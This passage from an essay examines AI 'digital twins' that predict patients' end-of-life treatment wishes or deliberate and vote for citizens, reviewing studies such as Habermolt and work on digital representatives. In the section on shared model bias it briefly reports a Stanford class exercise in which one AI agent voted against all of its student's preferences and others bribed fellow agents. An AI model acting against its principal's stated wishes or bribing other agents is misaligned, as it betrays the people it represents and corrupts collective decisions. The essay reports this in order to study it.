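Surrogates may also replace the patient's values with their own. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a survey in which nearly 6,000 people considered imaginary patients aged 85. People who would want life-sustaining treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it. They were less likely to recommend it for a patient with dementia, even when the patient had asked for it in an advance directive.

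### From similar people to the patient's own words

Shalowitz and colleagues tested replacing the relative with a rule, which predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The same rule applied to every patient. It was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, compared with 78.4 per cent for surrogates facing the same scenarios.

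In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they proposed surveying many people about their background, values and treatment preferences. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would want. Critics objected that Ana's age and religion are not her reasons for wanting anything.

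Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded with a version built from the patient's own material, which they call a "digital psychological twin". For Ana, it would work roughly like this:

1. While she is well, she chooses which records the system may use. If she never did so, her sister might give permission.
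2. The builders collect her emails, health records and answers to questions about treatment. They might add the results of a game in which she trades a longer life against pain or cost, or ask her relatives to fill gaps.
3. They fine-tune a language model on this material, running the medical records through training more often than, say, her shopping history, so that they count for more.
4. After the accident, a doctor describes her condition and asks the model what she would choose. The model also estimates how certain she would be, and how much say she would want her sister to have.
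5. Her sister and the doctors consider the prediction along with everything else they know.

### The tests so far

Nobody has published a full test of this design. The closest study is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), in which Starke, Schopp and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, one on the kind of data found in health records, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6 per cent. None of the models learned from a person's own writing, so the study provides little evidence about what a diary would add.

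Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tried something closer to a twin. Fifteen people in Singapore told an agent running on GPT-4o about their values, then decided whether they would want resuscitation in five scenarios. After each decision, they saw what the agent would have chosen for them and why. They accepted its choice in 65 of 75 cases (87 per cent). But in nine of those, the agent had contradicted the decision they had just made, so it had predicted only 56 of the 75 decisions (75 per cent).

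The most interesting result is that when people disagreed with the agent about their own resuscitation, they changed their answer to match the agent's in 9 of 19 cases. Sim and colleagues suggest that the agent's reasoning helped them reflect. It may have, but the changed answers don't count towards the agent's accuracy, because its predictions were self-fulfilling in those cases.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) hope for much better results. They cite Park and colleagues' interview twins and argue that about 85 per cent accuracy would far exceed what most relatives achieve. However, that figure is adjusted for people's own inconsistency, while the relatives' 68 per cent is not. The twins' unadjusted score was 69 per cent, and the questions were about social attitudes, not treatment choices such as whether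 to use a ventilator.

*Patient preference predictors revisited* found none of these systems in clinical use 18 years after the original proposal. Ahmad, a researcher at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, is working towards models that would be right about two-thirds of the time (Ars Technica, *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?*, 2025), no more often than relatives are.

### Predicting a choice and making one

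The philosopher Marco Annoni objects that even a perfect prediction would not be an exercise of Ana's autonomy, because autonomy involves taking part in the decision. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) describes a reply in which Annoni says the patient must have expressed the preference through "some specific act of self-determination". If Ana wrote in her diary that she would hate to live on a machine, she was recording a feeling, not instructing her doctors.

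Earp and colleagues answer that their predictor draws on what the patient said and did, which connects it to her values. That makes its prediction relevant, but Annoni is right that the prediction is still not the patient's own decision. The same is true of a guess by Ana's sister, so if doctors may consider her guess, they may also consider the predictor's. But Ana may have appointed her sister to decide for her, and her sister, unlike the predictor, can answer for the decision afterwards.

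The twin could also be right for the wrong reasons. Marchegiani argues that if Ana's records show what she would want, her family can read them without the model, and if they don't, the model fills the gap with general patterns from its training. It is then a population predictor that looks personal. Earp and colleagues suggest that the model could cite its evidence, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live the way a friend's father did after a stroke. Marchegiani replies that nobody can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer back to a particular email. Training also discards when the remark was made, to whom, and whether it was a joke.

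Marchegiani would instead build a search tool that quotes the patient's own statements for and against a treatment, with their dates and sources. Retrieval had the same advantage in Ana's job decision. But it puts privacy at risk, since a search for Ana's views on life support might reveal messages about an affair to her family.

Ana may have left many small clues about her wishes but no clear statement, and her sister would then have to combine them. In the studies Dawes described, people were good at knowing which facts mattered but bad at combining them, so a model might still help. But it should show the clues as well as its conclusion.

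### Which Ana?

Some people change their minds about how they want to die. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences were stable but roughly 30 per cent changed unpredictably. Marchegiani imagines a woman who for years repeats her church's teaching against withdrawing life support, then begins to doubt it and tells only a close friend. A model fine-tuned on her messages would probably repeat the older view because it appears in them more often.

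People also misjudge how they would feel. Someone may say for years that they would rather die than live with a spinal injury, yet many people with such an injury find life better than they expected. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* points out that a successful algorithm would copy this mistake.

Earp and colleagues say the predictor should aim for treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen differently. For example, doctors shouldn't withhold a drip just because she was terrified of needles. This would let the twin correct some of Ana's errors. But as with the ideal adviser, researchers couldn't check its answers by asking people what they would choose.

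Dementia makes the question harder, because the patient may still have wishes. Suppose Ana recovers but has dementia at 80. She enjoys her days, but at 40 she wrote that she would refuse antibiotics in that condition. Ronald Dworkin argued that her earlier judgment about her life as a whole should govern. Rebecca Dresser objected that this sacrifices the interests of the present patient. A twin trained on the younger Ana's writing reproduces her earlier judgment, so following even an accurate twin means adopting Dworkin's view. Earp and colleagues do say that carers should ask about a patient's present attitudes, which may matter in their own right.

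### If the sister disagrees with the twin

The patient's sister could treat the prediction as evidence, the hospital could follow it unless the sister gives a good reason not to, or the prediction could be binding.

| Role of the prediction | If her sister disagrees | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Her view prevails | She may defer to it, or it may rest on the wrong reasons |
| Default | She has to argue against it | The same, and nobody can show that it is right about Ana |
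| Decision | Her view makes no difference | All of these, and Ana never made the choice |

Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose the twin is right 71 per cent of the time and her sister 68 per cent, the question is yes or no, and their errors are unrelated. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the twin is

(0.71 × 0.32)/(0.71 × 0.32 + 0.29 × 0.68) = 0.54

That is close to a coin toss, and a poor reason to make Ana's sister prove her case. If the twin's answer matches hers, the same method gives an 84 per cent chance that both are right. So at today's accuracy the twin is most useful when it supports her sister's view, which might also spare her sister some of the distress of deciding alone. Their agreement would be less reassuring if they shared mistakes, such as assuming Ana wants what most people want.

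In practice, the twin's answer can become the decision, even if it is meant only as evidence. A grieving relative may find it hard to resist a direct answer, especially one phrased as Ana would have phrased it. Annoni and colleagues' complaint about the word "twin" is strongest here, because Ana's sister might feel that she was overruling Ana herself. Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to use the predictor, and that doctors already expect families to justify their views. They add that a disagreement might reveal that a relative is following their own wishes. These points are reasonable, but declining becomes difficult once the doctors have seen the answer. A neutral tone and a plain statement of uncertainty would help. If Ana's relatives disagree with each other and the hospital uses the twin to break the tie, the twin has made the decision, whatever its official role.

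No one can find out afterwards whether the twin was right about Ana, either. If doctors switch off the ventilator, she can't tell them that she wanted to live. If she recovers, the experience may have changed her view. Earp and colleagues recommend comparing predictors with relatives on imaginary cases, and studying patients shortly before they lose the ability to decide. These tests can show that a method works on average, which is all anyone knows about relatives too. But a method that works on average can still make more errors for some groups than for others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often contain little about what marginalised patients want, and that Black and Hispanic patients in the US are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. A model trained on those records could repeat the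 disparity whether or not it reflects what those patients wanted.

### If Ana had agreed beforehand

Ana's permission would settle whose view should count for more, so her sister wouldn't have to guess that too. The experienced surrogates in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* wanted to control how decisions were made, though 21 of the 26 liked the idea of a predictor. Patients may see it differently. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 per cent still put family involvement first after learning how often relatives are wrong.

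How much further the permission goes depends on what she authorised. Letting the twin read her diary makes the twin only a source of evidence. If she wrote "if I can't decide, follow the twin unless my sister has strong reasons not to", she has chosen who should speak for her, much as she would by appointing a surrogate. This instruction answers most of Annoni's objection, because she chose the method herself. But it does not make the twin more accurate or its reasons better, and her views may have changed in the years since she wrote it.

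Ana also couldn't withdraw her permission if she were in a coma, whereas she could cancel her rule about late-night emails the next morning. Delegation is safe partly because the person who delegates can end it, so someone else needs that power when she can't use it. This is a strong reason never to let the twin's prediction be the decision itself, even with her consent. Her sister should be able to overrule the prediction, and the permission should lapse unless Ana renews it every few years.

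The twin would be better used while Ana is well, to draft an advance directive for her to correct and approve, as Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style (discussed by Earp and colleagues) suggest. The approved directive would be her own act, which no later prediction can be. But Sim's participants often gave in when the agent contradicted them, so Ana should write her answers before she sees the draft. Her doctors would then have her instructions and, for situations she hadn't foreseen, a record of how often the twin had been right about her.

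## Can a twin deliberate or vote for a citizen?

Unlike a patient in a coma, most citizens who miss a public decision could have taken part if they had had the time. Suppose that in the week Ana has to respond to her job offer, her council asks residents whether to close her street to cars. The papers run to 80 pages, but her twin could read them in seconds and take part in her name.

### A twin for every citizen

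César Hidalgo, who studies collective learning, had this idea in January 2018, during a conversation in Santiago about the future of democracy. Hidalgo explains in *Augmented Democracy* that earlier experiments in direct democracy had attracted few people. Madrid let residents decide how to spend €30 million in one round, but only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean site that let the public vote on bills before the senate drew only a few thousand votes per bill. Hidalgo concluded that people lacked time and "cognitive bandwidth", not ways to communicate.

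In his design, each citizen has a twin that predicts how they would vote on every bill. Citizens supply the data, correct wrong predictions and choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace. He wanted to start with unofficial, non-binding trials.

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, fine-tuned models to predict people's preferences on policies from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models predicted these preferences better than the assumption that everyone supports whatever their side's candidate proposes. These "twins" were based on little more than demographic facts and some choices between pairs of policies.

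In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) wants each citizen's twin to cast a real vote on every piece of legislation. The citizen would decide how much freedom to give the twin and when to step in. Lavi worries that people could manipulate the twins or the public, so she would protect basic principles with a constitution that is hard to change. She also sees something close to a paradox in the plan, because the leaders who set it up would have to give up their own power.

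Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe a more cautious proxy in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025). It would vote without asking when its owner's past behaviour made the answer clear, and ask otherwise. It could also guess Ana's answer to a new question and check with her, so that she learned how far to trust it. They imagine ballots with hundreds of questions, but Ana would probably check each answer less carefully on a ballot that long.

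### Can anyone represent a will?

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau rejected political representation, arguing that a will cannot be represented because it is either a person's own or someone else's. He accepted that deputies could prepare laws, but held that any law the people had not ratified in person was void. He thought the English were free only while electing members of Parliament.

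More accurate twins would not satisfy Rousseau. Even if Ana's twin correctly predicts her vote about the street, she still hasn't voted. His own remedy would be to have the twins draft laws and the citizens ratify them, but ratifying every law would take up the time the twins were supposed to save.

Most democracies have accepted representatives anyway, partly for a reason Edmund Burke gave the voters of Bristol in 1774. He told them that a representative owes them his judgment and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. *Training AI to Govern for Us*, an account of a Stanford class in which students built political agents, applies this to AI. On most issues people don't know what they think, so an agent has to interpret their values without replacing them with its own. A twin that only copies Ana's opinions gives her none of the judgment Burke described, but any judgment it adds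 comes from a model she didn't elect.

The law does not currently let software vote for a citizen, which is consistent with Rousseau's view. Even in Britain, which allows proxy voting, the proxy must be a person. Twins can still take part in non-binding discussions, and one public platform has tried this.

### How Habermolt works

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where AI agents deliberate for their users. When the paper was written, the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

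If Ana joined, an agent would interview her and save what it learned in a memory file. It would then look through the open deliberations on a schedule she set and join those where it judged that it had enough information about her. For each one, it would use the memory file to write a short opinion in her name. She could also send it to a particular deliberation, and it would first interview her about that topic.

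The agents then look for a statement the group can agree on. Any agent can propose one, and every agent ranks them all. The Schulze method picks the winner by comparing the statements in pairs. One statement beats another if more agents prefer it, and a statement that beats all the others wins. Sometimes no statement does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then looks at chains of victories from one statement to another and rates each chain by its weakest victory. The winner is the statement whose strongest chain to every rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

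Ana could inspect and change anything her agent had written, and the site would recalculate the result. Each week the site would email her the agent's contribution that seemed most likely to misrepresent her.

To see whether the agents expressed different people's views, Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match. Average similarity was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users and 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. This difference is only suggestive, because just 33 opinions followed a topic interview and people can agree for good reasons. Longer profiles did not make the opinions less alike, and if anything made them slightly more so. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with "Technical safety governance is", even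 though nearly all the agents had substantial profiles. It is hard to believe that 36 people would have opened with the same words.

Users could have corrected this, but of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only eight had ever revised one. Some were presumably satisfied, and others may not have cared because nothing depended on the outcome. The low number of revisions is a problem for Schneier and Sanders's proxy, which learns from its owner's corrections.

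In the few complaints on record, users toned down overly strong claims, for instance by changing "essential" infrastructure to "supporting". They also added considerations that the agent had left out, and one asked for simpler language. The site had instructed its agents not to use "however" or present both sides, which may explain why users had to put the qualifications back. A correction to Ana's memory file would affect only her agent's later opinions, so she would have to find and fix the earlier ones herself.

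The winning statements were broadly acceptable but vague. Two AI judges rated them as more representative of the participants than statements from nine other methods, but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model that had read all the opinions and been told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but represented the participants less well. Ana's council might therefore learn that residents want "safe and accessible streets" and still not know whether to close her street.

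### The same outcome from the wrong vote

Low and colleagues used the similarity of opinions as a rough sign of whether agents represented their users. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose an exact standard. A digital representative doesn't have to use the same words as its principal. It is faithful if the group's decision is, on average, worth as much to the participants as it would have been with the principal present. In simplified notation, its error is

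D = max L(E[Q(ω)], E[Q(ω′)])

ω is the outcome when Ana takes part, and ω′ is the outcome when her twin does. Q gives the value of an outcome to each participant, E averages that value over chance, and L measures the gap between the two averages. The maximum is the largest gap across all the decision rules and ways of valuing outcomes in the test. A perfect representative has D = 0.

This standard sensibly ignores differences in style. It also counts small errors that grow over several rounds of discussion, which a comparison of single answers could miss. But a twin can meet the standard and still misstate the view of the person it represents.

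Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe vote on closing the street. Ben and Chloe are in favour. Ana is against it because her sister drives over on Sundays, but her twin votes in favour.

| Rule | If Ana votes | If her twin votes | Is the outcome the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority decides | The street closes, 2–1 | The street closes, 3–0 | Yes |
| Closure needs everyone's consent | The street stays open | The street closes | No |

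If the test includes only the majority rule, the twin counts as perfectly faithful in this vote, even though it voted against her wishes. Adding the unanimity rule would expose the error, and so would testing the twin in groups where the other two disagree. The result therefore depends on which rules and groups the testers choose.

Even under the majority rule, Ana's objection is lost, because the council sees a unanimous vote and concludes that nobody objected. In a discussion, she might also have told Ben about her sister, and he might have suggested opening the street on Sundays. That would have changed the outcome, so a test could catch the twin's mistake only if it covered the discussion as well as the vote.

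Jarrett and colleagues found something similar when they tried out their standard on records of British participants who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers then replaced people's criticisms with ones that language models wrote based on each person's written opinion. With fine-tuned models, the predicted value of the final statement to the participants changed little or not at all.

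However, when the researchers replaced only one person's criticism, an AI judge found the final statements about equally close to the originals whichever model wrote the replacement, including a small model with no special training. They think this is because the mediator tends to disregard criticisms that differ from the rest. If a process ignores dissenters, a bad representative looks faithful because it can do little further damage to the outcome.

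The models also had each person's opinion on the question, which Ana's twin might have to guess. Another model, not the participants, estimated what the outcomes were worth to them. Jarrett and colleagues say they built the representatives for simulation and do not advocate using them to replace human accountability.

### Views that don't exist yet

Ana may have no settled view about her street. At the meeting she might hear from a neighbour who needs a car to get to dialysis, or from a parent whose child was nearly run over. If she forms her opinion by listening to them, her twin would have to predict both what they would say and how it would affect her.

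Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, compared simulated citizens with a real public deliberation. In 2017 a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0 per cent at the start, 59.3 after the panel had studied the arguments, and 59.2 after a three-day meeting. The researchers built 498 agents from real respondents' survey records, gave them summaries of the arguments and had them debate in groups of six. They ran this with six language models, and each time the agents ended with a majority against resuming.

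The agents changed their positions, but often not because of one another. When each agent was shown only its own earlier contributions, the final results were within nine percentage points of those from the debates. Agents were also less likely to accept an argument labelled as coming from another participant than the same argument with no source. When the argument was labelled as their own previous statement, 81 to 93 per cent switched sides.

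These agents knew only a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, so a twin with Ana's diary might do better. The real meeting also had experts and moderators. But more personal data might not fix the way the agents responded to arguments. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar failure. After reading balanced information, GPT-5.1's simulated partisans became more hostile to the other party, while real people became less hostile.

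Ana would also miss the chance to change her mind. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among priorities in AI safety. Each person took part in three ways, on different topics: speaking in a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent that had interviewed them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. People's own preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they spoke for themselves and 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them.

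The difference is statistically significant but small, so an interview may prompt much of the reflection that a discussion does. But the discussion partners were all AI agents, and a real neighbour who needs dialysis might have affected Ana more than a simulated one.

### One model, thousands of votes

If most citizens used twins built on the same few models, the twins would share mistakes. Before any discussion in the Korean experiment, support for resuming construction ranged from 29 to 89 per cent depending on the model. Using the same kind of records, three models produced a majority in favour and three produced a majority against, so in a real vote the choice of model would have decided the result.

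A bias that the twins share can do this even if they are fairly accurate. Suppose that 55 per cent of a large city's residents want to close a street. The accuracy figures below are invented.

| | Right about supporters | Right about opponents | Right overall | Twins voting to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors equally likely both ways | 70% | 70% | 70% | 52% |
| Shared lean against closing | 60% | 90% | 73.5% | 37.5% |

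The twins in the second row are more accurate on average, but they reverse the result. Adding more citizens doesn't help, because their twins have the same bias. So a high fidelity score for each person's twin isn't enough to show that a vote among twins would give the same result as a vote among the citizens.

Actual accuracy may be lower. In the Stanford class, thirty students trained agents to vote on ten shareholder proposals, and the agents voted as their students did 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. When the agents later traded votes in a mock legislature, one voted against all of its student's preferences without giving a clear reason. Others bribed agents that were already on their side.

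Twins could also give some citizens more influence than others. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents that wrote longer messages or cooperated less moved the final budget closer to what the people they represented wanted. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. A weaker model cost people a few dollars in the market for Anthropic's employees, but in politics it would mean that some citizens' views counted for less, even though each citizen had one agent.

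### Compared with no voice at all

Defenders of political twins can accept much of this and still argue that the alternative may be worse. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys point out that groups constantly make decisions without the people they affect, as when a tenants' committee approves a rent increase. They want agents to speak for people who are now absent, not to replace those who already take part. If Ana was never going to read the 80 pages, an imperfect account of her view may be better than none.

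Some evidence supports this. Participants in the budget experiment rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 when a single AI wrote the policy. They rated speaking and sending an agent as about equally fair. *Generative AI voting* (2026) simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections and found that AI representatives could make results fairer to people likely to abstain, especially under proportional counting methods. Abstention matters because, as Schneier and Sanders note, poorer people often vote less.

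But a council can also learn from how many people don't reply. If 300 of 5,000 residents respond, councillors can see that they haven't heard from 4,700 people, and they might knock on doors or hold another meeting. If twins respond for those 4,700, participation looks complete, and a council short of money could stop consulting people and run the simulation instead. Low and Duys themselves warn of a system that "looks participatory only on the surface", and accept that predicting someone's preferences is far from having a mandate to act for them. They also worry that people who send agents will lose the habit of arguing things through with others.

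The reply is therefore a good argument for letting twins contribute to a discussion but a poor one for letting them vote, because a mistaken vote can change the result, while a mistaken contribution just gives the council another argument to consider. The council should also count the twins' contributions separately from those that residents wrote or approved, so that the record still shows the 4,700 absences.

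Ana's twin could do more for her as an adviser. It could tell her that the council is about to decide on her street, summarise the 80 pages, and ask whether she has thought about her sister's Sunday visits. She could then send the council two sentences of her own. This would take her perhaps ten minutes, so with hundreds of decisions she would have to choose the few that mattered most to her.
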